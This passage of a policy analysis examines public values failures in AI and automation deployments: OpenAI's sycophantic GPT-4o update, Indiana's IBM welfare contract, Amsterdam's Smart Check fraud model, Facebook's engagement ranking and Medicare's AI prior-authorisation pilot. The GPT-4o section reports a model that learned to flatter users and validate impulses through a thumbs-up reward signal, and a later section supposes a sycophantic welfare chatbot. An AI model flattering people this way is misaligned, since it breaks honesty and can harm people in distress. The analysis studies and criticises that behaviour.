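Both failures can look like a badly chosen proxy, such as the health software's use of cost to measure need. A better measure corrects a bad proxy, but more accurate measurement doesn't fix a short time horizon. A hospital could record perfectly how its patients feel on the day they go home and still not know how many fall ill again within a year. In a false substitution, the thing itself has changed as well as the measure. When an artificial pond replaces a wetland, the pond is a false substitute and its acreage is a bad proxy. Counting species would improve the measure but wouldn't bring back the original wetland.

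### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to agree with and please users.

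The cause lay in a late stage of training called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

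A change of weights can have this effect. In an invented example, a man asks a model whether to spend his savings on a business selling heated umbrellas. The model writes a frank reply and a flattering one, and two signals each score both replies out of ten.

| Reply | Main signal | User feedback | Total if feedback counts for 10% | Total if feedback counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 8 | 4 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
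| Flattering | 5 | 9 | 5.4 | 7.0 |

Neither reply has changed, but training now favours the flattering one.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally showed good results, and the small number of users given the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests used to decide the launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

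The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. The software developer Simon Willison found that explanation thin. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's longer explanation of 2 May to a good report on a service outage. Both explanations come from the company, and neither gives the weights or the test scores, so an outsider cannot check how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

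The company's admission fits the short-horizon criterion closely, but part of the fault was a bad proxy. The man with the umbrellas might click thumbs-up today and regret it when his savings run out, and only a later measurement would capture that. But an expert reading the same reply that day could have recognised the flattery. OpenAI's plan to test for sycophancy before each launch addresses the proxy. Its plan to weight long-term satisfaction addresses the horizon, though perhaps not very well, because someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may stay satisfied with it for years.

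The criterion also requires a public value that the update worked against. Flattery alone hardly qualifies, since no society has agreed that its members are entitled to a frank chatbot. The safety of people who are ill or in distress is a much better candidate. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for them. That user was only testing the model, and OpenAI has not estimated how many people in real distress received similar replies. American states that sued OpenAI in 2026 allege that ChatGPT caused serious harm. Even if the courts accept these allegations, an analyst would have to connect a particular harm to the April update, which most users had for only three or four days.

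Launching the update was a short-sighted decision, but the company withdrew it within days, which counts against a diagnosis of public values failure. On the published evidence, the update was a misaligned deployment that the company corrected in time.

But the rollback is weak evidence that OpenAI can correct short time horizons in general. The company found the problem through two days of user feedback and internal signals. It used short-term feedback to fix a mistake that short-term feedback had helped to cause, which worked because the flattery was obvious. If an update made people slightly more dependent on the chatbot each month, they might keep clicking thumbs-up, and nobody would complain in the first few days. Facebook's engagement ranking may be a closer match for that slower harm. OpenAI has promised to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests look good.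 The best evidence that it keeps this promise would be an update that the company held back even though users liked it.

### Indiana replaces its caseworkers

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, set out to modernise a welfare system he considered wasteful and open to fraud. That December the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM. The contract covered food stamps, cash assistance for poor families with children (TANF), and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes.

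Until then, each caseworker had looked after a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the application. Wu and Meyer (2023) report in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* that about 1,500 of the state agency's 2,200 employees then moved to IBM's call centres. A computer there placed tasks in a queue, and claimants spoke to a different person each time they called. Claimants now applied online or by telephone and sent in their documents for scanning.

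The call centres left tens of thousands of calls unanswered, and the backlog of unprocessed documents grew from about 11,000 in December 2007 to nearly 283,000 by early 2009. According to the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation whose Indiana branch sued the state, an applicant might have to send 20 or 30 documents, and the state would reject the application if a single one was missing. The state then wrote to tell the applicant that they had failed to cooperate.

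By 2009 more than a million residents had lost benefits or failed to get them, and denials were up 54 per cent on the previous three years, according to The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*. Those figures include counties that kept their caseworkers and people whom any system would have refused. They also come from a recession, when more people apply. Wu and Meyer have better evidence. The new system reached only 59 of Indiana's 92 counties before the state halted its expansion, so they could use records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare those counties with the others, where enrolment had previously followed the same trend.

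| Programme | How often recipients renew | Effect on enrolment after one year |
|---|---|---|
| TANF | Every 6 months | Down 24% |
| Food stamps | Every 6 to 12 months | Down 15% |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | Down 4% |

The losses were largest where people had to renew most often, and Wu and Meyer attribute much of the difference to the burden of renewing. They also found that people who failed to get onto a programme were less needy on average, which an economist might regard as good targeting, but those who dropped out at renewal were poorer, less educated and more often disabled. Four years after the state abandoned the system, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 per cent lower than elsewhere, so a study with a short time horizon would have missed part of the damage here too.

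Later payments could not make up for all of this. The Nation reports that Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, lost Medicaid and could not afford insulin for seven months. A lawyer at Indiana Legal Services explained that an applicant might win a case after a year, but most people stop getting medical care while they wait. Back payment lets someone who borrowed from a relative repay the loan, but it does not undo the effects of seven months of uncontrolled blood sugar.

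### A bad substitute or a bad contractor

Indiana clearly had no satisfactory substitute for its caseworkers in 2008. It is less clear whether the plan was wrong or IBM carried it out badly, and the criterion fits well only if the plan was wrong. Because the call centre did not answer its telephones, its failure does not show what a competent call centre could have done.

Daniels cancelled the contract in October 2009, with effect from December, and called the scheme a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". The state replaced it with a hybrid system that moved eligibility work back to local offices and restored more face-to-face contact. The Nation notes that similar schemes in Florida and Texas had already failed, which makes bad luck with one contractor a less convincing explanation.

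The courts concentrated on the contractor, because the state and IBM had sued each other over the contract. A trial judge wrote in 2012 that neither side deserved to win and awarded IBM $52 million. The Indiana Supreme Court overturned the central finding in 2016, ruling that IBM had materially breached the agreement. The trial court then set the state's damages at $128 million, which left IBM owing $78.2 million once the state's own debt to IBM was subtracted. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that result in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019), in an opinion by Justice David.

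The damages included $125 million for the extra cost of moving to the hybrid system. Justice Slaughter objected in a partial dissent that the state had never ordered this system from IBM. The original contract was for remote eligibility, without the additional local staff and offices, and the state had later changed its mind. Whether or not this objection is right as contract law, it is useful for diagnosis because claimants would still have had no caseworker of their own if IBM had delivered everything the state ordered.

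In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), a separate case about what the state owed claimants, Justice Dickson wrote for the same court that the denial letters violated due process because they gave only a standard reason, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income", without the facts behind it. The court also held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled claimant, was entitled to reasonable help with her application, but not necessarily from a caseworker. A substitute could therefore be legally satisfactory if it gave her what she needed to apply.

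### What could replace a caseworker now

A language model can now hold a long conversation about a claim, read a scanned payslip and explain a rule in simpler words. Whether it can replace a caseworker depends on which part of the job an office gives it. The last column below gives a judgement on each part, assuming the office has tested the model's accuracy.

| Part of the job | What went wrong in Indiana | Is a language model a satisfactory substitute? |
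|---|---|---|
| Explaining rules and forms | Callers waited 20 or 30 minutes on hold | Yes, for most people |
| Finding gaps in a file | One unreadable page could sink an application | Yes, if it can name the page and ask for it again |
| Interviewing | Operators did not understand a deaf applicant's relay service | Yes, for people who can type or speak to it |
| Following a family's case over time | Every call reached a different operator | Yes, if it has the whole file |
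| Making allowances | A woman in hospital with terminal cancer lost her benefits after missing an interview | In part, because an official has to authorise exceptions |
| Taking responsibility for mistakes | The state blamed errors on the claimant | No |

Even in 2007, closing some of the gaps did not require artificial intelligence. A printed letter could have told applicants which document was missing. The last two rows are different because closing those gaps depends on authority. A model might identify terminal cancer as a good reason to miss an interview, but this does not help the patient if the office's rules end her benefits anyway.

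In its May 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI reported that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. This suggests that many people will discuss private matters with a machine. But the update also made the model sycophantic, which would be a danger in a welfare office. A good caseworker tells a claimant that her form is wrong, that a payslip is missing or that she does not qualify. A sycophantic model might tell her that the application looks excellent, and she would give it a thumbs-up days before the refusal arrived.

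There is also evidence that AI can speed up official paperwork. *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes how Wisconsin's licensing department used AI to shorten the wait for the licences that nurses, builders and others need before they can work. The department issued 35 per cent more licences in 2023 and 2024 than in any earlier two-year period, and new workers earned an estimated $54 million more because they could start sooner. The increase in licences might have other causes, such as more applicants. Issuing a nurse's licence is also easier than helping a family through an illness and an eviction, so this evidence supports using AI to process files more than using it for the rest of the job.

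The strongest argument for using a language model is that many claimants have no caseworker for it to replace. The Beeck Center estimates that eligible Americans fail to collect more than $140 billion in federal benefits each year, partly because the paperwork is too hard. A chatbot could help people who would otherwise give up on the forms. But the Center also found that a significant share of the American government's AI is used to look for fraud and other problems, and an agency looking for those might use the same chatbot to collect reasons to refuse claims.

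Human caseworkers had faults too. Until the 1960s, white caseworkers used vague rules about a "suitable home" to exclude Black families from welfare. In Indiana, a caseworker and members of a church defrauded the state of $62,000. Schiff, Schiff and Pierson, in *Assessing public value failure in government adoption of artificial intelligence*, treat human responsiveness as a public value and cite Indiana as a case where automation put it at risk. But they report that people in their survey experiment seemed largely indifferent to its loss, and they note that citizens may prefer software if it reduces officials' bias and arbitrary power.

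Neither ChatGPT's popularity nor Wisconsin's licences involved giving a model responsibility for families on welfare. A state that wanted to test a model in that role could copy the one useful feature of Indiana's rollout, which reached only some counties. It could introduce the model in half its counties, keep caseworkers available in all of them, and count how many eligible people in each half lost their benefits at renewal.

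### Oversight, well-being and sustainability

Human oversight, well-being and sustainability are the entries on AI principle lists that come closest to these two criteria. Human oversight normally means that a person can supervise a system and overrule it. Both cases appear to meet that standard, since people at OpenAI tested the update, chose to release it and withdrew it, and state officials in Indiana kept the final decision on eligibility. To find the fault at OpenAI, an assessor would have to ask whether a tester's unease could stop a launch that users liked. In Indiana, claimants lacked a person to help them, and a principle about supervising decisions does not obviously require one.

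Well-being works much better as a standard. An assessor who started from it could have tried the new GPT-4o on people who were ill, angry or about to do something rash, and found the problem before release without any theory about time horizons. It is probably the more useful standard for this case. An assessor could also have used it to condemn the harm in Indiana, but almost any standard would have been enough once the harm was visible.

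On the lists, sustainability mostly means the environment and energy, although it sounds like the closest match to a long time horizon. An assessor applying it to ChatGPT might have asked about electricity use without learning anything about flattery. The OECD's list groups sustainable development with well-being, which gives an assessor more room to ask about slow harm to people, but it doesn't specify a period to examine.

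The substitutability criterion would have been most useful in Indiana before the state signed the contract. An official applying it would have had to list what caseworkers did for families and find out who would do each task afterwards. The state's main goals were to reduce fraud and administrative costs, improve access and move people into work, and it could pursue all of them without making such a list. The criterion might also have delayed useful changes, because almost any new system replaces something that somebody valued. Online applications suited people who could not take a day off to visit an office, and Indiana could have introduced these applications while leaving the caseworkers where they were.

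## Failures of public voice: welfare screening and social media ranking

Indiana could have learned what its caseworkers did for families by asking the families. Two criteria for public values failure concern whether people get to say such things and whether saying them makes any difference. One, from Bozeman's 2002 list, is a breakdown in the mechanisms for articulating and aggregating values. The other, which Bozeman and Johnson added in 2015, is damage to the public sphere.

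### A broken mechanism or a lost argument

Elections, consultations and advisory councils are meant to carry people's values to whoever makes a decision. Bozeman and Sarewitz think these mechanisms can fail when something stifles or distorts the expression of public values. Their example is a campaign finance system that creates a conspicuous gap between what voters value, according to polls, and what their representatives value.

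Bozeman and Johnson call the public sphere a "precursor value" because people in a democracy have to discuss their public values before they can identify or achieve them. The value is the discussion itself, which can survive the loss of an institution that hosted it, as when a town's newspaper closes but residents go on arguing about the town's affairs at meetings and online. Conversely, a social network can attract more users every year while the discussion on it gets worse.

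People who lose an argument may complain that nobody listened, so the complaint alone is not enough for a diagnosis. The objection should have reached somebody who could act on it while there was still a choice, and that person should have answered it. Suppose a town council closes a swimming pool. If the swimmers spoke before the vote, and councillors who could have kept the pool open explained why they preferred to spend the money on buses, the swimmers lost an argument. If the council had already signed the demolition contract, the mechanism for public voice failed, even if every swimmer got to speak. An analyst therefore needs dates, meeting minutes and a list of who had the power to decide.

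The outcome is much weaker evidence. A flood might stop the demolition, which would please the swimmers although nobody had listened to them.

### Amsterdam builds a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to choose which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were making this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). During an investigation, the city can demand an applicant's bank records, summon her to city hall or visit her home unannounced, and her payments may arrive late. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, and it projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

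The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had just shown how badly such software could go wrong, and the city followed nearly all the advice in the principle lists. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how each characteristic affects a score. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry, lists assessments of its effects on data protection and human rights. It also describes human oversight in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

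The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality and gender, but other characteristics can stand in for them, so the city tested the results for bias.

For this it had to choose a definition of fairness. It chose the false positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account by one of the newsrooms that investigated Smart Check, gives the first model's results under four definitions:

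| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of applicants who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

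By the city's definition, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

The team responded by reweighting the training data. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose past cases had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose cases had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and a suspicious file, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal.

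However, the gap in the last row of the table grew, and full-time parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before. Some conflict of this kind is unavoidable if groups differ in how often their applications contain serious errors. Suppose 20 of every 100 applicants in one group have made such errors, and 10 of every 100 in another. A model catches all of them and also wrongly flags 10 of every 100 applicants in each group. The burden of needless investigation is equal, but a flag is wrong one time in three for the first group and one time in two for the second.

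### The welfare recipients object

The strongest objection to Smart Check came from Amsterdam's Participation Council and had little to do with these percentages. The council, made up of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare policy. The city presented the project to the council in autumn 2021. In March 2022, two months before the team ran its initial model, the council advised the city to stop.

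According to the city's own account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council had three objections. It thought treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. It objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the project disproportionate, since it estimated that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables, then continued the project.

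The Algorithm Register also mentions proportionality, but as an advantage of Smart Check, because a more accurate model would lead to fewer needless investigations. The city was comparing the software with its caseworkers, and the council with the size of the problem. Both are normal uses of the word. An assessor working from a list of principles could have accurately recorded that the city had consulted the people affected and considered proportionality.

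The recipients may simply have lost an argument. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that they would ever have supported the project and thought there was "too much emotion" in the group. An advisory council has no right to a veto, and 15 people cannot speak for all of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients. The city also changed the model in response to what it heard.

The dates count against this reading. Elected city councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, a year after the recipients gave their advice and the month officials had scheduled for the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said it was clear that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote. So the recipients' objection to Smart Check's purpose seems to have gone mainly to the people building the software, who could delete a variable but were unlikely to decide that the city shouldn't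 profile applicants at all.

The councillors did not need to understand boosting machines to debate that. Bozeman and Sarewitz make a similar point about stem cell research, where the science was esoteric but the public still argued about the values at stake. In *Curbing Algorithmic Kafka*, a dissertation on how Dutch public bodies design such systems, Nouws (2026) goes further, proposing that calls for AI ethics give politicians opportunities to stifle political debate. The Amsterdam case supports this only in part. The ethical assessments took up years in which councillors could have debated the purpose, but there is no sign that anyone intended them to prevent a debate.

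### The pilot and the decision to stop

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Investigations increased, although the aim was to reduce them. They were also hardly more likely to find a real problem.

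Lighthouse Reports plausibly attributes the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city could have raised the threshold, but that would not necessarily have removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain.

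The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable, reporting that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing because it published its data and code, though it relied on the city to run the tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports also says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

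Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. Earlier that month Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city, had recommended ending the project because its usefulness did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. In April 2024 the city council agreed with the decision. Smart Check had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

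### Did public voice work?

The recipients got the result they had asked for in March 2022, but apparently for a different reason. The city had set the condition that it must be able to rule out unintended discrimination, and after the pilot it could not. If the error rates had been equal, that reason would no longer have applied, but the objection about a 3 per cent fraud rate would have been just as strong.

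Part of the political system did work, because the elected opposition protected a value on which nearly everyone agreed. Groot Wassink told councillors that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a badly biased algorithm. But the recipients had asked whether the city should profile them at all, and IJmker worried that the city's many protocols had obscured that question. De Zwart asked a related question: why not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply?

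The articulation criterion therefore fits the period from when the recipients gave their advice until the pilot. It does not support a diagnosis of complete public values failure, because elected politicians ended the project before it became permanent. They acted too late for anyone the pilot had wrongly sent to an investigator.

The city then gave the job back to caseworkers, although its own tests had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In an April 2026 article in Cursor, *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that completely preventing algorithmic discrimination is almost impossible, partly because one can only really establish it after it has occurred. If she is right, hardly any model could have met the city's condition, and the caseworkers could not have met it either.

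In January 2024 the city abolished the Participation Council. Its formal decision, Gemeente Amsterdam (2024), states that an evaluation had found the participation system was not working properly. The decision doesn't mention Smart Check, so it isn't evidence of retaliation. The rules for a successor, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), bar former members but require the city to weigh timely advice explicitly in its decisions. The requirement is an improvement, but officials can meet it without involving the elected council.

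Neither tool would have been enough in Amsterdam. The bias tests that the lists recommend showed which groups the model treated worse, which an analyst of public voice could not have learned from meeting minutes and dates. A year before the pilot, the articulation criterion could have revealed a problem with how the city was making its decision, but it could not have shown that the recipients were right about the purpose.

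### Facebook's points for interaction

Facebook affects public voice on a much larger scale, because its ranking software chooses which posts people see first. In late 2017 users were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. This was a commercial problem for Facebook, which announced in January 2018 that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions". According to Gizmodo, Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a way to put personal connections ahead of viral news and videos, for the sake of users' "happiness and health".

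The new measure gave points to each kind of response. The Wall Street Journal (2021), which reviewed internal documents, reported that a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. The software predicted how likely a user was to respond to a post in each way, multiplied each probability by its points and added up the results. In an invented example, it compares two posts for one user:

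| Response | Points | Chance for a friend's holiday photo | Chance for a quarrel about race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| Emoji reaction, such as "angry" | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Substantial comment | 30 | 2% | 8% |
| **Expected points** | | **1.20** | **2.95** |

The user is ten times as likely to like the photo, but the quarrel ranks higher unless the adjustment for friendship more than doubles the photo's score. Most of the difference in score comes from comments, and a furious comment adds as many points as a kind one, so points are a poor measure of how meaningful an interaction is.

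One Facebook employee warned that favouring emoji reactions might also favour spam, misinformation and clickbait, and Nieman Lab (2021) reports that this proved correct. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained in 2018 that a post that had people arguing about race was spreading while articles on self-care and animals did poorly. BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining because it depended on Facebook for its audience.

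A 2019 internal report is more relevant to public voice. It recorded that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had told Facebook's researchers that the change "forced them to skew negative in their communications on Facebook", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of the press coverage. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared that people would use Facebook less. The company eventually reduced the value of the "angry" reaction to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blog post about the documents. In the example above, the quarrel would still lead by 2.45 to 1.10 if emoji reactions earned no points.

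In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, the company said the change was meant to improve people's experience and argued that partisan divisions had been growing for much longer. The documents cannot refute this, because they show what employees, publishers and parties believed, which is weak evidence of cause. In 2019, a tracking company found that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated many Facebook pages, but Nieman Lab noted that such content might have increased regardless of the algorithm.

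### What the feed experiments found

Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, at least on the people in them. Academics ran the largest with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 23,000 consenting Facebook users and 21,000 consenting Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first instead of the ranked feed. This group spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no significant effect on how polarised they were on issues or in their feelings about the other party.

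A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. It found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, and ruled out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations.

The experiment on X, formerly Twitter, produced a different result. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that worked without the company's cooperation. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and the extension moved them down the feed for some participants and up for others. The 1,256 participants used it for ten days during the 2024 US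 election campaign, then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer such posts became about 2.1 points warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 points colder. The researchers equate a shift of this size with about three years of change in the American population.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of about 20 points, a two-point shift is 0.1 standard deviations, which is too small for the Nyhan experiment to have ruled out. The interventions also differed, because the X experiment moved only the hostile posts, while the Nyhan experiment showed the newest posts first. The extra untrustworthy content suggests that this removes the good effects of ranking along with the bad. However, the X experiment ran for only ten days, and nobody knows whether its effect would last.

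The comparison group in 2020 may also have been unrepresentative. Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so its ranked feed differed from the usual one.

### What the public sphere criterion can claim

None of these experiments tested the 2018 change, which would have required comparing the old points with the new ones. They also measured polarisation, whereas the criterion is about open discussion. Citizens can dislike each other intensely and still debate a tax in public, or get on well because nobody mentions politics. So neither the 2020 results nor the result from X shows whether Facebook failed the criterion.

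The parties' complaint is closer to the criterion because it concerns what politicians say to the public. If a party stops posting about its housing plan and attacks its rivals instead, even a reader with a calm feed never hears about the plan. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users cannot detect this, because parties still write for the millions whose feeds haven't changed. The complaint is therefore important, but it may not be true, since the parties were unnamed and any politician might prefer to blame an algorithm for a negative campaign.

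This evidence supports the claims that Facebook's points rewarded quarrels, that the company had been warned of this, and that ranking can change how people feel about their opponents. That is enough to call the 2018 change a misaligned deployment, because it conflicted with the company's stated purpose and probably made an important institution worse at hosting public discussion. To diagnose a failure of the public sphere, an analyst would also have to show that people could no longer discuss public values openly, on Facebook or anywhere else, but they still had newspapers, broadcasters, meetings and rival platforms.

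Applying the principle of well-being would have led to a diagnosis faster. Zuckerberg had promised happiness and health, so an assessor could have asked users whether the new feed made them feel better or worse and compared their answers with those of people who still had the old one. This survey would have missed any change in what the parties were writing.

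## Public functions in private hands: Medicare coverage decisions

People in Amsterdam disagreed about Smart Check, but everyone agreed that the city was responsible for screening welfare applications. Two of Bozeman's criteria concern who is responsible for a task. An imperfect monopoly exists when private parties perform a function that should be reserved to government in the public interest, and scarcity of providers exists when nobody is available to provide a recognised public value.

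### Outsourcing, private monopoly and the two criteria

Neither criterion covers every public service that depends on a company. A criminal court might meet one or the other, or neither:

| Situation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A company records the hearings, and a judge decides the cases | Ordinary outsourcing |
| The company's staff decide the cases | Imperfect monopoly |
| The only maker of recording equipment overcharges the court | Private monopoly, which is a market failure |
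| No interpreter speaks a defendant's language, so she cannot follow her trial | Scarcity of providers |

Even if the company's staff decided every case correctly, this would still be an imperfect monopoly, because people expect a public authority to decide their cases. Entsminger (2022), in *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, draws a related distinction between violating a public value, as a judge does by taking a bribe, and failing in the means of providing it.

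It is hard to establish which functions society has reserved for public institutions. Criminal trials clearly are, but private arbitrators routinely settle contract disputes and few people object.

Scarcity is easier to recognise, although it can occur in a market that works well. Bozeman and Sarewitz give the example of airlines that cut rural services after deregulation. The airlines may be using their planes efficiently, but people in small towns can no longer fly.

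### Medicare Advantage and nH Predict

Americans with Medicare can choose between two versions. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays a private insurer a set amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. The insurer keeps more of the money if it approves less care, though unhappy members can leave.

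Medicare Advantage insurers widely use prior authorisation, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's approval before a treatment. Many of them hire technology firms to make these decisions, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval. In 2023, less than 1 per cent of its spending on outpatient and similar services needed it, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

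The best-known dispute about software in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The tool compares a patient leaving hospital with earlier patients to estimate how long she will need care, for example in a nursing home. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and stop paying too early. They also allege that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time. Even if that figure is right, it can't be taken as the tool's error rate, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

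UnitedHealth says that nH Predict helps staff and families plan a patient's care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families' claims for breach of contract and of good faith proceed. He did not decide whether the tool had caused wrongful denials. In October 2024 Senate investigators reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the timing alone does not prove that software caused the rise.

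If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth broke its promises to its members, which is a serious violation of a public value. But the case does not clearly meet the criterion of imperfect monopoly, because Congress invited private insurers into Medicare and UnitedHealth's members could have chosen traditional Medicare instead. The criterion fits better when patients did not choose a private decision-maker, as in a pilot that began in traditional Medicare in January 2026.

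### How the WISeR pilot works

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, calls the pilot the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through 2031. According to Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), the pilot covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain. It excludes emergencies and services that patients could not safely wait for.

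A doctor in these states can ask for approval before providing one of the services. One technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI. If the company refuses a request, Medicare will not pay. The doctor can instead treat the patient first, but the same company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

CMS stresses that a licensed clinician must review every refusal, and the coverage rules stay the same. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records, notes that little is known about how the algorithms work or what data they were trained on. Nobody outside the programme can therefore tell how much a clinician's judgement depends on the software's recommendation.

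The companies earn money when they refuse requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by taking the average cost of the service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. The EFF, quoted by Courthouse News, says a company can receive up to 20 per cent of the savings.

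Suppose a company refuses a request for a $5,000 nerve stimulator. At 20 per cent, it would earn $1,000 for refusing and nothing for approving. The safeguards weaken this incentive. The company loses the payment if the doctor resubmits the request successfully or wins an appeal, and it bears the cost of each new review. Doctors can resubmit as often as they like and can ask to discuss the case with another clinician.

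These safeguards work best when doctors keep contesting refusals. If the company wrongly refused 100 stimulators and doctors got 60 of the refusals reversed, it would still earn $40,000 from the other 40, which only an audit could catch. CMS has promised regular audits and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the pilot, so a company that refused everything would probably not last long, though one that was slightly too strict might.

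### The first nine months of evidence

The pilot started badly. The EFF's lawsuit produced letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes them:

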